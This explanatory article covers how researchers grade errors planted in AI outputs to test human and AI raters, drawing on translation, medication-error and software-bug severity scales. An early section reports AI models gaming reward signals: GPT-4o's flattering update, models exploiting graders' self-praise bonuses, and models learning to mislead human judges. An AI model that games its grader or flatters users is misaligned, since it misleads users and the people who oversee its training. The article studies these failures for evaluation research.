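# Grading the severity and consequence of errors planted in AI outputs

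## What is a planted error, and what does it mean to grade one?

A planted error is a flaw that a researcher deliberately puts into an AI output to test whether a rater will notice it. The output may be an essay, a computer program, a medical order or a worked sum, and the rater may be a person or another AI model. Because the researcher knows where the flaw is and what is wrong with it, they can count the rater's hits and misses. Software engineers use a similar method, called mutation testing, to check their own tests. They break a program in a known place and see whether the tests fail.

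Grading a planted error means stating how much it matters. A study that scores every error as one hit or one miss treats a misspelt word and a tenfold overdose alike. Researchers grade errors in several ways, which do not always agree.

### How ratings train a model

Much of the interest in raters comes from the way companies build AI systems. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Later stages of its training use ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this works. The company gives the model a prompt, the model writes responses, and a set of reward signals rates each response. An update then makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

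OpenAI wrote that account after an update to its GPT-4o model went wrong. For the update, released in April 2025, it had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and fed their anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting this behaviour, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

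A rater who cannot see some type of flaw gives a flawed answer the same mark as a sound one. This may do little harm for a single answer, but over a long training run the model shifts towards whatever earns marks. The unseen flaw goes unpenalised, and if it makes answers look better, training reinforces it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave this worry as a reason for their work in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, an early study that used deliberately misleading summaries.

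In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism by planting a weakness in an automated grader. They added a bonus of 0.5 to its score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They then trained a small model on the score with the bonus and separately recorded the score without it. In six of eight settings, the score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus, but only 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The other two settings did not show this pattern, and the researchers suggest this may be because the model rarely produced the rewarded behaviour.

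This can happen without anyone installing a weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models against ordinary graders that check answers against a list of criteria, and had three stronger models review the graders' decisions. At intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three stronger models rejected. With a weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The most common fault, accounting for about a third of the wrongly credited criteria, was accepting an answer that contained only one of the two things a criterion asked for.

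The evidence on human raters is weaker. In the experiment behind *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the type of training just described), people judging answers to reading questions were wrong 42.9% of the time before the training and 58.5% after it. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a later ICLR Blogposts article by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll, examined the code and found that the model supplying the rewards was never given the stories the questions were about. The model in training was usually given too little of them to work out the answer. When the three repaired one version of the experiment, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the exploitation disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human judges, and they accept that training on human feedback creates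 an incentive to mislead. But the original figures are a poor guide to how strongly ordinary training acts on that incentive.

### The planted-error design

Ordinary AI outputs make a poor test of a rater, because nobody has a full list of their flaws. If a reviewer passes a report, the report may be sound or the reviewer may be careless. Planting removes most of that doubt. The researcher starts from an output believed to be correct, the clean version, and changes one thing in it. One planted error in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), for instance, turns a "2.25× speed-up" at the start of a scientific paper into "2.5×", while the results section still gives 2.25×. The researcher records the place and nature of the change, shows the altered output to the rater, and checks whether anything in the rater's report matches the record. Clean versions go to the rater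 as well. Two numbers come out:

- detection rate = planted errors that the rater flags ÷ planted errors shown
- false-alarm rate = clean outputs that the rater flags ÷ clean outputs shown

The first number needs the second because a rater that objects to everything catches every planted error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI reviewers. The best caught 71 errors and made 512 comments across the ten papers, while the worst caught 30 and made 125. Litvak did not measure false alarms, but notes that the more successful systems tended to raise more issues in general, so some of the gap may come from volume. Volume can't explain all of it, since one system made 704 comments and caught 66 errors.

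*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports an extreme case. AI judges checked how AI agents had carried out tasks in an electronic health record system, such as ordering a drug. Judges that saw only an agent's final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. Their detection rate alone would have looked respectable, so Ghafouri subtracts the false-alarm rate from it, which gives roughly zero for those judges.

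Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) use a fuller version of this design in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They made four copies of each of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. One copy had no planted errors, and the other three had four each, one in the citations, one in the mathematics, one in the numbers and one in the general argument. Spreading the twelve errors over three copies kept each copy closer to a normal paper than putting them all in one would have. Twelve AI reviewers then read the copies, and a panel of three models from different companies decided whether each review had caught each error.

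Even a "clean" copy may well contain mistakes from the original published paper, and a reviewer who finds one has done nothing wrong. Zubeldia and colleagues therefore checked complaints about clean copies before counting them as false alarms. The false-alarm rate was below 10% for most of their reviewers.

The same design works on people. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked twelve experienced teachers to check an AI judge's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had secretly moved 34 of the scores by two points or more on a five-point scale. They later excluded eight of these because the experts had no clear consensus or because spotting the error took knowledge from outside the video. The teachers caught the remaining 26 false scores 44% of the time and objected to 10% of the correct scores.

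### Three boxes and a delivery fee

A small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A customer asks what three boxes cost at $4 each, with $5 for delivery. The question mentions that a box weighs 2 kg and asks for a closing note on the currency. The clean version of the answer reads:

*Each box weighs 2 kg. Three boxes at $4 each cost 3 × 4 = $12. Delivery adds $5, so the total is $17. Prices are in US dollars.*

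Here are six ways to spoil it.

| Version | What the researcher changes | Total given | Effect | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Delivery" becomes "Delivrey" | $17 | cosmetic | commission |
| 2 | The box weighs 3 kg | $17 | local | commission |
| 3 | 3 × 4 = 14, carried through | $19 | answer-changing | commission |
| 4 | 3 × 4 = 14, then the correct total | $17 | local | commission |
| 5 | The delivery fee is missing | $12 | answer-changing | omission |
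| 6 | The note on currency is missing | $17 | cosmetic | omission |

A cosmetic error is a flaw of form that leaves every claim intact. A local error is a wrong claim or step that the final answer does not depend on. An answer-changing error changes the final answer or a decision based on it. The last column records whether the error is a commission, which is something wrong that is present in the output, or an omission, which is something needed that is missing from it.

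Most of the table is easy to fill in, but versions 4 and 6 need explaining. Version 4 contains the same false statement as version 3, but the error counts as local because the total is still right. A careful reader will wonder where the $17 came from, since $14 and $5 do not add up to it. Version 6 counts as an omission only because the customer asked for the note. Leaving it out has no consequence, since the question was already in dollars. If nobody had asked for the note, one could fairly say that version 6 has no error.

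### Severity, consequence and subtlety

A single ranking of the six versions from harmless to serious would mix three properties. Severity is how bad someone judges an error to be on a stated scale. Consequence is what the error changes in the answer, the decision or the harm done. Subtlety is how hard the error is to notice, whatever its severity.

In version 4, the severity of the error differs from its consequence. The customer pays the right amount, so the error does them no harm. A teacher marking the reasoning might still give it a low mark, perhaps lower than version 3, where the last step at least follows from the one before. Both judgements are reasonable because they use different scales.

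Consequence also depends on what the reader does with the output. The wrong weight in version 2 is harmless to a customer who only wants the price, but it changes a decision if the customer uses it to decide whether to carry the boxes home. Medical studies face a more serious version of this problem. Some of the faults that Ghafouri planted multiply the drug dose in an AI agent's order by ten but leave the agent's final answer unchanged, so a test that compared only final answers would miss them. Ghafouri's rules put a tenfold overdose at the highest level of potential harm, although no clinician has reviewed those levels. Some researchers screen errors for consequence before the test. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), for example, includes a planted error only if it could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

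An error's subtlety can vary independently of its severity. The misspelling in version 1 is trivial and easy to spot. The missing fee in version 5 makes the total $5 too low, but the arithmetic shown is correct, so the rater has to reread the question to notice the omission. Researchers can record the two properties separately, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) did for bugs that contractors had hidden in computer code. Those bugs were both harder to catch and more severe than the ones reviewers had already found in ordinary output.

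Many studies combine how serious an error is and how easy it is to notice in a single scale. Zubeldia and colleagues grade their planted errors by "severity", but call the levels subtle, clear and blatant. Among errors in numbers, the lowest level is a mismatch in the second decimal place and the highest is a set of percentages that add up to more than 100. The reviewers mostly caught more errors at higher levels. They may have been attending to what matters, or blatant errors may simply be easier to see, and a single scale cannot distinguish between these explanations. The video study has the same problem. Teachers caught 29% of the false scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, but a score that is further off is both worse and more conspicuous.

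The headline figures from these studies are close together but describe quite different abilities. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted only errors that overturn a key claim of a scientific paper, and filtered out trivial edits. The best of its five models found 39.1% of the errors when it could name ten suspect passages per paper, and 19.2% when it could name three. Zubeldia and colleagues tested several reviewers on astrophysics papers, and one of them, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with detailed instructions, caught 37.3% of the errors. It caught 11% of the citation errors and 58% of the errors in numbers. The teachers' 44% concerned false scores for videos.

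Suppose a researcher plants ten errors in answers like the one to the sum about the boxes: four misspellings and six wrong totals. A rater that flags every misspelling but no wrong totals catches 40% of the errors, and so does a rater that flags four wrong totals but no misspellings. The 40% figure alone doesn't show which kind of error a rater catches.

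## Which scales separate trivial errors from serious ones?

To tell those two raters apart, a researcher needs a scale that puts misspellings and wrong totals on different levels. Translators, hospitals and software companies already grade errors, and a researcher can borrow their scales. The same error can rank high on one scale and low on another, because the scales measure different things. Translation scales mainly measure damage to a text, medical scales measure harm to a patient or a change in treatment, and software scales measure the effect of a fault on users.

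### Translation: penalty points

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework for grading translations, came out of an EU-funded project in 2014. An evaluator, usually a professional translator, marks each error with a type, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity level. A formula then turns the marks into a score. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has used MQM since 2021 to judge competing systems.

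Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, set out the four usual levels:

- **Neutral:** a change that the evaluator would merely prefer, or a fault that is not the translator's.
- **Minor:** an error with a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose.
- **Major:** an error that seriously affects those qualities, either because it loses or changes a significant part of the meaning or because it sits in a prominent or important place.
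- **Critical:** an error that makes the whole text unfit for its purpose or creates a risk of serious physical, financial or reputational harm.

By default, these levels carry 0, 1, 5 and 25 penalty points. The customer decides how many points to tolerate. A customer for legal translations might allow five points per thousand words, while a customer for technical help that users write for one another might allow 28. Evaluators can also give some types of error more weight than others, so that a minor inaccuracy in a contract adds more points than a minor lapse of style.

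Many organisations fail a translation for a single critical error. This rule matters most for long texts. A 5,000-word translation whose only error is critical gets five penalty points per thousand words, which would pass if the limit were ten.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted MQM to compare leading machine translation systems with human translators. Professional translators marked up to five errors in each segment, a passage of one or more sentences. The researchers then applied these weights:

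| Error | Points |
|---|---|
| Neutral remark | 0 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Major error | 5 |
| Non-translation (a segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors) | 25 |

A segment with one major error, two ordinary minor errors and one minor punctuation error scores 5 + (2 × 1) + 0.1 = 7.1. A perfect segment scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 25. Three translators rated each segment, and the researchers averaged their scores.

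Minor punctuation errors carry so little weight because they affect the look of a text but not its meaning, and because software can easily correct them. In the English-to-German translations, punctuation accounted for a fifth of all the errors that the translators marked, but because of its low weight it contributed only 0.039 of the 2.408 points that the average machine-translated segment received. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as the researchers' example of "Let's eat, grandma" without its comma, still receives the full five points.

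To set the weight for a major error, Freitag and colleagues fixed the minor weight at 1 and tried major weights from 1 to 10, with 10 being the value the MQM guidance then recommended. For each weight, they used resampling to check how stable the ranking of the translation systems was. They chose 5 as the best balance between keeping the ranking stable and telling the systems apart. The weight therefore suits ranking translation systems, but it is not based on any measurement of how much more a major error harms a reader than a minor one does.

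Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level because its definition usually depends on what the text is for. Klubička, Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena (2018), in *Quantitative Fine-Grained Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems*, give the example of an instruction not to push a button that is translated as an instruction to push it. Whether this error is critical depends on what the button does. Freitag and colleagues were grading general news, with no particular use in mind, and expected the line between major and critical to be highly subjective. They thought translators would find it easier to separate true errors from mere imperfections, although translators often disagree about that distinction too.

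The division into major and minor errors affected the results. Ranking the ten English–German translations by major errors alone matched the full ranking except for one swapped pair. Minor errors were a much poorer guide for Chinese–English, where one human translation came second out of ten on the full score but would have come last on minor errors alone.

### Medicine: harm done and decisions changed

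Hospitals that track mistakes with drugs can grade them with an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention, an American body known as NCC MERP. The current version of the index, NCC MERP (2022), has nine categories:

| Category | What happened | Group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances arose that could cause an error | No error |
| B | An error occurred but did not reach the patient | Error, no harm |
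| C | The error reached the patient but did no harm | Error, no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm that there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it | Error, no harm |
| E | Temporary harm that required treatment | Error, harm |
| F | Temporary harm that required a hospital stay or prolonged one | Error, harm |
| G | Permanent harm | Error, harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive | Error, harm |
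| I | Death | Error, death |

Harm includes pain and any impairment of the body or mind. The categories that involve temporary harm, permanent harm or death require only that the error may have contributed to the outcome, not proof that the error was the cause.

The index classifies an error by the severity of its outcome, according to the council's revision note (NCC MERP, 2022). The same error can therefore fall into different categories, depending partly on luck and on other people's vigilance. For example, a medical note might list no allergies for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. Until someone acts on the note, it is category A, a circumstance that could cause an error. If a doctor prescribes penicillin and the pharmacist stops the order, the case is category B. If the patient takes the drug and has no reaction, it is category C, and if the patient dies, it is category I.

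A planted error in a test never reaches a patient, so it has no outcome to grade. Researchers who use the index have to grade the harm that the error could do, as Ghafouri did for faults planted in drug orders. To do this, they have to guess how many people would miss the error before it reached a patient.

Another approach is to judge whether an error could change what a doctor does. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, used this test on medical notes OpenAI's GPT-4 had written from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management (the care that follows, such as tests, drugs and referrals) if left uncorrected,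 and as minor otherwise. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 contained something the transcript did not support, and the doctors rated 84 of those as major.

This test suits planted errors better than an outcome scale because a clinician can apply it before anyone has acted on the note. In the allergy example, the false line would be major from the start. The phrase "when nobody corrected it" also means the clinician doesn't have to guess whether a pharmacist or another safeguard would catch the error.

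However, the test gives only a yes or a no, so a note that leads a doctor to choose a slightly worse painkiller and one that leads a doctor to miss a cancer both contain a major error. Asgari and colleagues therefore graded the possible harm of major errors on five levels (minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic) and combined this grade with how often such errors occurred. On this second scale, "major" covers the death of one patient and "catastrophic" covers the death of several, so "major" has two different meanings within the study.

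The frequency part of their method was designed for checking a product before release. It is less useful for planted errors, since whoever plants them decides how often they occur. All the researchers who developed the method worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first instructions they tested. That is a reason for some caution about the error rates, though it has little bearing on the definition of a major error.

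### Software: severity and priority

Software companies keep lists of known faults, or bugs, and have to decide both how bad each one is and when to fix it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, used to record mainly the second of these, as a bug's priority. In *Changes to the Firefox Bug Triage Process*, an announcement to Mozilla's developers, Humphries (2020) explained that using priority alone "conflates severity with scheduling". Developers would now have to give every Firefox bug a severity as well:

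- **S1, catastrophic:** for example, the bug destroys data, blocks development or may affect more than a quarter of users, and there is no way round it.
- **S2, serious:** the bug badly impairs a major function and has no satisfactory workaround.
- **S3, normal:** the bug blocks a function that is not critical, and a workaround exists.
- **S4, small or trivial:** the bug is cosmetic or has little or no effect on users.

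Priority is the order in which developers should fix bugs. At Mozilla, P1 means the current release cycle, P2 means one of the next two cycles, and P3 means the backlog. P5 means that Mozilla will not fix the bug itself but will accept a patch from someone else.

Severity and priority can easily differ. A misspelling of the company's name on its start page is trivial, but someone may fix it that afternoon because it is embarrassing and takes a minute to repair. A serious fault in a feature due for removal may never be given high priority. A researcher grading planted errors wants to measure only severity, because priority depends on staff, deadlines and the work a repair takes, and a rater can see none of these in an AI output.

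A software severity level reflects how bad a single failure is, how many people encounter the bug, and whether they can work around it. Mozilla's *Defect Severity*, a guide for developers, rates a bug S2 if it is bad or frequent enough that it could make people switch browsers. It also rates bugs that involve contractual partners S2 unless they are S1. A mild fault that affects many users, or one important partner, can therefore outrank a worse fault that affects few users.

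The labels also change meaning from one team to another, so a count of "catastrophic" errors means little without the definition that the judges used. Mozilla's *Bug Triage* adapts the severity definitions to describe a bug's effect on the release engineers' process, and treats severity as one input to priority. Mozilla's guide for Firefox gives a failure of web search from the address bar as an example of an S1, or catastrophic, bug. At NASA, a catastrophic software fault is one that causes injury or death, or the loss of the mission or something essential to it.

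NASA's software handbook also shows how easily severity and priority are confused. It recommends at least two severity levels, major and minor, with "trivial" or "editorial" as further options for faults that do not affect normal operation. But its sample scale, which one part of NASA uses, labels the top level "P1 - Critical" and defines it as a priority for making changes.

### Fitting the scales to three levels

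The table below gives the closest match between each scale and the three levels from the example of the boxes: cosmetic, local and answer-changing.

| Scale | What the judge decides | Closest to cosmetic | Closest to local | Closest to answer-changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | How badly the error damages the text for its purpose | Minor | Minor or major | Major or critical |
| NCC MERP index | What happened to the patient | No match | B to D | E to I |
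| Diagnosis-or-management test | Whether the error could change the patient's care | Minor | Minor | Major |
| Mozilla severity | How badly the bug affects users | S4 | S3 | S1 or S2 |

The match is loose, largely because a local error can change the meaning of a sentence without affecting any decision. If a translator had introduced the wrong box weight, an MQM evaluator could reasonably call the error major, even though it doesn't change the price. The medical notes contain many such errors. Of the 191 unsupported statements that Asgari and colleagues counted, 107 were minor, meaning the doctors did not think they could change the patient's diagnosis or care.

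The diagnosis-or-management test handles such cases well, but it puts them on the same level as cosmetic flaws. A misspelt street name and an invented symptom both count as minor errors if neither would affect treatment. Anyone testing whether a rater checks facts would need to separate the two.

The size of a change doesn't indicate how serious its consequences are, either. Removing the decimal point from a dose of "1.0 mg" turns it into "10 mg", and with some drugs a tenfold overdose can kill. Yet the edit deletes only one character, like the missing comma in the sentence about grandma, and looks like a typing slip. A study that sorted its planted errors by how much text they changed, or by whether they involved punctuation, would class this one as trivial.

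The penalty MQM gives the missing decimal point depends on the version. On the four-level scale, an evaluator would call the error critical because it creates a risk of serious physical harm. The penalty would be 25 points, and many organisations would fail the text immediately. The weights of Freitag and colleagues have no critical level, so the penalty would be five points, the same as for five awkward phrases. That ceiling did little harm in a study of news translation, but it would be a poor choice for a test of whether raters catch dangerous medical advice.

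Flaws of form can also move up a scale. MQM counts an error as major if it confuses or misleads because it appears in a prominent place, so a mangled headline may be more serious than the same mistake in a footnote. Prominence overlaps with some of what the previous section called subtlety, since readers are also more likely to notice a mistake in a headline. Mozilla's guide gives S2 to a bug that hid an important message from people who used the browser's dark colour scheme, even though the wording of the message was presumably correct. It gives S3, above the level for cosmetic issues, to a bug that left visual marks around circular images.

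The index for medication errors fits the three levels worst, because it classifies errors by what happened afterward. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose and a pharmacist stops it, the error belongs in category B, among those that did no harm. By the definition used here, it is answer-changing, because the error changed the order itself. The index also has no category for cosmetic errors. Category A covers situations where no error has yet occurred, and a misspelling in a drug order might or might not belong there, depending on whether someone could mistake the word for another drug.

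Grading planted errors directly on the three levels, with a named reader and a named decision, is therefore safer than converting someone else's labels. A translation error that a judge marked "major" may be local or answer-changing, depending on how the text is used.

### What a weight of 5 assumes

MQM's severity levels are ordered categories, so they rank a major error above a minor one without specifying how far above. Penalty points quantify the difference, which lets an evaluator add up errors of different kinds and compare two texts with a single number. But setting the weights also means judging how many errors of one kind equal one of another.

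A weight of 5 makes one major error as bad as five ordinary minor errors, or fifty minor punctuation errors. Suppose translation A has one major error and translation B has six minor ones. With a weight of 5, A gets 5 penalty points and B gets 6, so A is better. With a weight of 10, A gets 10 points and B is better. The MQM guidance that Freitag and colleagues summarise recommended 0, 1, 10 and 100 points for its four levels, but the later default is 0, 1, 5 and 25, which reverses the ranking of A and B. The ordered categories alone don't rank the two translations, because A has fewer minor errors and B has fewer major ones.

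Each error also carries the same weight however many there are. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations whose evaluators felt that a single major mistranslation was enough to fail a one-page sample. A formula that scales linearly with length would allow about seven such errors in seven pages, but the evaluators wanted to fail the longer text after three or four. Quality specialists surveyed by Lommel and colleagues also became stricter per page as samples grew longer, perhaps because each error made them more alert to the next. The researchers propose replacing the linear formula with a logarithmic one.

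Adding points also assumes that each mark stands for a separate error. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where an annotator marked one mistake twice. A system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German with a verb that means "typed in", and the wrong verb led to a wrong auxiliary verb elsewhere in the sentence. The paper also points out that if a text with two major errors is repeated, its penalty doubles from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse. Dividing the penalty by the number of words, as the standard MQM formula does, solves that problem but not the double marking.

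Kocmi and colleagues' method has only two levels, major for errors such as a changed meaning and minor for errors such as faulty grammar or style. After marking the errors, the annotator gives the whole segment a score from 0 to 100. They compared the results with an earlier ranking of 13 sets of translations by expert MQM annotators. The overall scores matched that ranking better than penalty points calculated from the errors the same scorers had marked. This suggests that people consider something the fixed weights miss, at least when they judge a translation as a whole.

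An organisation can also fit the weights to such overall judgements. One user of MQM, whose account Lommel and colleagues reproduce, started from old evaluations in which people had marked errors but decided freely whether a translation was acceptable. Some translations had failed with two or three errors and others had passed with twenty. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which evaluators began to reject translations, tried several sets of weights, and kept the set that came closest. It then tested the weights on new work and asked evaluators whether the score matched their impression. Weights fitted this way have a clearer meaning than default weights, but only for those evaluators and texts.

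The same choice arises when a researcher scores raters on planted errors. The example at the end of the previous section had ten errors, four misspellings and six wrong totals. Rater R catches all four misspellings and two of the wrong totals. Rater S catches three of the wrong totals and no misspellings. If every error counts as 1, R scores 6 and S scores 3. If a wrong total counts as 5, R scores 4 + (2 × 5) = 14 points out of a possible 34, and S scores 3 × 5 = 15. The two raters tie when a wrong total counts as 4, and S leads at any higher weight.

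A researcher can avoid that choice by reporting each level separately. R then detects 100% of misspellings and 33% of wrong totals, and S detects 0% and 50%. Anyone hiring a proofreader or checking invoices can use the figure they need. To get one ranking of the raters for both jobs, they still have to decide how many misspellings a wrong total is worth.

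## How can one test whether a planted error changes the outcome?

Separate detection rates for each level help only if every error is assigned to the right level. In the sum about the boxes, a wrong total clearly matters to the customer and a wrong weight does not. This is harder to judge in a computer program, a translation or a scientific paper. To assign levels, researchers have recomputed the answer, run the altered version, compared the meaning of the text before and after the edit, or aimed the error at a claim that the work depends on. Each method assigns some errors to the wrong level.

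### Recomputing the answer

When an output reaches its result step by step, a researcher can redo every later step that depends on the planted error and compare the result with the clean version's. In the answer about the boxes, the error 3 × 4 = 14 makes the total $19, while an error in the weight leaves the total unchanged because no later step uses the weight.

Version 4 has the same wrong step but the correct total, so its error counts as local. A researcher testing whether raters follow the reasoning could reasonably use $19 instead, the total that the stated steps lead to, and the same edit would then count as answer-changing. The researcher would need to say which total they used.

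Two errors can also cancel out. Suppose the answer says that 3 × 4 = 14 and that delivery costs $3. The total is $17 again, although either error alone would have changed it. Anyone who plants several errors in one output should therefore recompute the answer with each error alone and then with all of them together.

An error can change an answer without changing a decision. If an error raises the total for the boxes from $17 to $19, a customer with $20 can still afford them, but a customer with $18 would wrongly give up the purchase. The error counts as answer-changing in both cases, but researchers studying decisions would also need to know the customer's budget. Researchers would also have to decide how large a change in the answer counts. For example, the mildest mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted include a reversed sign on a term that contributes little to the result,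 so recomputing would show only a small difference.

The test also depends on which result the researcher checks. For Ghafouri's tenfold overdoses, the researcher should check the drug order rather than the AI agent's final message, because a nurse or pharmacist acts on the order.

Few scientific papers set out every step, so researchers often check only whether anything later in the paper uses the altered value. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, had a model plant errors in papers from eight fields and then filtered the edits against a checklist. The filter dropped edits that looked like typos, for instance because nothing later used the changed value, and edits that were not errors, such as a changed parameter that was still within its required bounds. The researchers checked 40 of the surviving edits by hand and judged 33 to be real errors, two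 not to be errors and five unclear. The doubtful cases were mostly altered numbers and claims about results.

This check is weaker than recomputing because a later step may use a value that the paper's conclusion doesn't depend on. For example, a wrong figure may feed into a table that the main argument doesn't use.

Software can do some of the arithmetic. When an AI reviewer complained about a number in a clean paper, Zubeldia and colleagues used a model to turn the complaint into a calculation and called the model again to confirm that the numbers appeared in the paper. They then ran the calculation as a computer program. This can show whether a number is wrong, but not whether anything important depends on it.

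### Running the altered version

If the planted error is in a computer program, one can run the program. In mutation testing, for example, an engineer reruns the tests on an altered program, called a "mutant". The mutant is "killed" if any test fails and "survives" if every test passes.

Suppose a shop's program waives the $5 delivery fee for orders of ten boxes or more, and the engineer changes "ten or more" to "more than ten". The two programs differ only for an order of exactly ten boxes, where the mutant wrongly charges the fee. Tests with orders of three and twelve boxes would both pass, so the mutant would survive them, but a test with ten boxes would kill it.

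Other mutants survive because they behave the same as the original program for every possible input. These are called equivalent mutants. Suppose the program adds up the price by counting boxes one at a time from zero, and continues while the count is less than the number ordered. If the engineer changes "is less than" to "is not equal to", the program still stops at the same point, because the count rises by one each time and cannot skip past the number ordered.

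Equivalent mutants, which are planted changes that don't affect a program's behavior, distort a test of raters because a rater who correctly passes one is marked as missing a bug. If three of twenty planted bugs are equivalent, a rater who judges all twenty correctly scores only 17. No general procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so someone usually has to examine the mutants that no test catches.

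Grading a planted bug reverses mutation testing by using the tests to judge the fault, so the grade is only as reliable as the tests. Weak tests make a serious fault look harmless, as the shop's tests did with the wrongly charged fee. A failed test shows that the program behaves differently for at least one input, but the difference may be trivial, such as a misspelling in a message that the test compares letter by letter.

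The number of failed tests is a poor measure of severity too. A bug that deletes customer records might break one test, while a changed page heading might break fifty.

Running every altered version of a scientific experiment is rarely practical, so Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, compared written descriptions instead. They rewrote experiments from published machine learning papers as proposals and made a copy of each with one flaw in the method. They kept a pair only if no single faithful implementation could satisfy both descriptions. An edit that fails this check changes the wording but not the experiment, much like an equivalent mutant. Edit size would have been little help in spotting such cases, since the median edit changed only 2% of a proposal of about 1,050 words.

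The check shows that the two experiments differ, but not that the altered one is worse. Training a model on 6,000 examples instead of 5,000 is a different experiment but may be just as sound. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also had people with graduate training in computer science or machine learning review a sample of the pairs, and estimate from these reviews that 86% of the pairs are valid (95% confidence interval 81% to 91%).

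### Comparing meanings

Most text cannot be run, but a researcher can check whether an edit changed its meaning. One way is to test for entailment. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. If A and B entail each other, they mean the same thing.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Xu, Tuan and colleagues (2022) used this idea to grade errors they had planted in hundreds of thousands of ordinary sentences. They wanted to train SEScore, a program that scores translations and other machine-written text, without paying people to rate examples, so they had a model estimate the severity of each error.

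The process starts with a correct sentence, z₀. At each step, the software inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps some words, which gives z₁, then z₂, and so on for up to five edits. No edit may overlap an earlier one. After each edit, a language model trained to recognise entailment estimates ρ(a, b), the probability that text a entails text b. The severity of edit i is then:

- −1 if ρ(zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ) ≥ 0.9 and ρ(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁) ≥ 0.9
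- −5 otherwise

The sentence's score is the sum of its edits' scores, with −1 for each minor error and −5 for each severe one. These values follow the translation weights of Freitag and colleagues. One of the researchers' examples has four edits and a score of −12, so two of its errors are minor and two are severe. The lowest possible score is −25, for five severe errors. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.9 because it agreed best with people's severity ratings on separate data.

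Grading one edit at a time gives each error its own score. A single comparison between the original sentence and the final version would give −5 whether the software had planted one severe error or five.

To see what severity added, the researchers trained another version of SEScore that gave every error −1, so it learned only to count errors. They compared both versions' scores with those of professional translators. For single segments, they took the share of translation pairs that SEScore ranked in the same order as the translators and subtracted the share it ranked in the opposite order. The result would be 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for guessing. For whole translation systems, they measured the correlation between SEScore's average scores and the translators'.

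| Test set | Segments: errors equal | Segments: with severity | Systems: errors equal | Systems: with severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German 2020 | 0.249 | 0.273 | 0.549 | 0.706 |
| English–German 2021 | 0.103 | 0.139 | 0.608 | 0.629 |
| Chinese–English 2020 | 0.234 | 0.261 | −0.058 | 0.684 |
| Chinese–English 2021 | 0.097 | 0.108 | 0.278 | 0.501 |

Severity raised the correlation in every comparison. The gains for segments are small. A rise from 0.249 to 0.273 means ranking about 64% of pairs correctly instead of 62%. Some of the gains for systems are much larger, but each of those correlations was calculated from only 10 to 17 systems.

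The translators' scores also count a major error as five times as bad as a minor one, so a program trained on the same two weights has an advantage in matching those scores. The results are therefore good evidence that the entailment rule imitates how translators mark errors, but they provide little evidence of how the errors would affect a reader.

Applying the rule to the answer about the boxes shows the difference. The table assumes that the model judges entailment correctly.

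| Version | Change | Severity by the rule | Total given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Delivrey" | −1 | $17 |
| 2 | The box weighs 3 kg | −5 | $17 |
| 3 | 3 × 4 = 14, carried through | −5 | $19 |
| 4 | 3 × 4 = 14, then the correct total | −5 | $17 |
| 5 | No delivery fee | −5 | $12 |
| 6 | No note on currency | −5 | $17 |

Five of the six versions count as severe, but only two give the wrong total. Even the version missing the note on currency scores −5, because the longer text entails the shorter one but not vice versa. Any deletion that removes information fails the test for the same reason, even if the information is unimportant.

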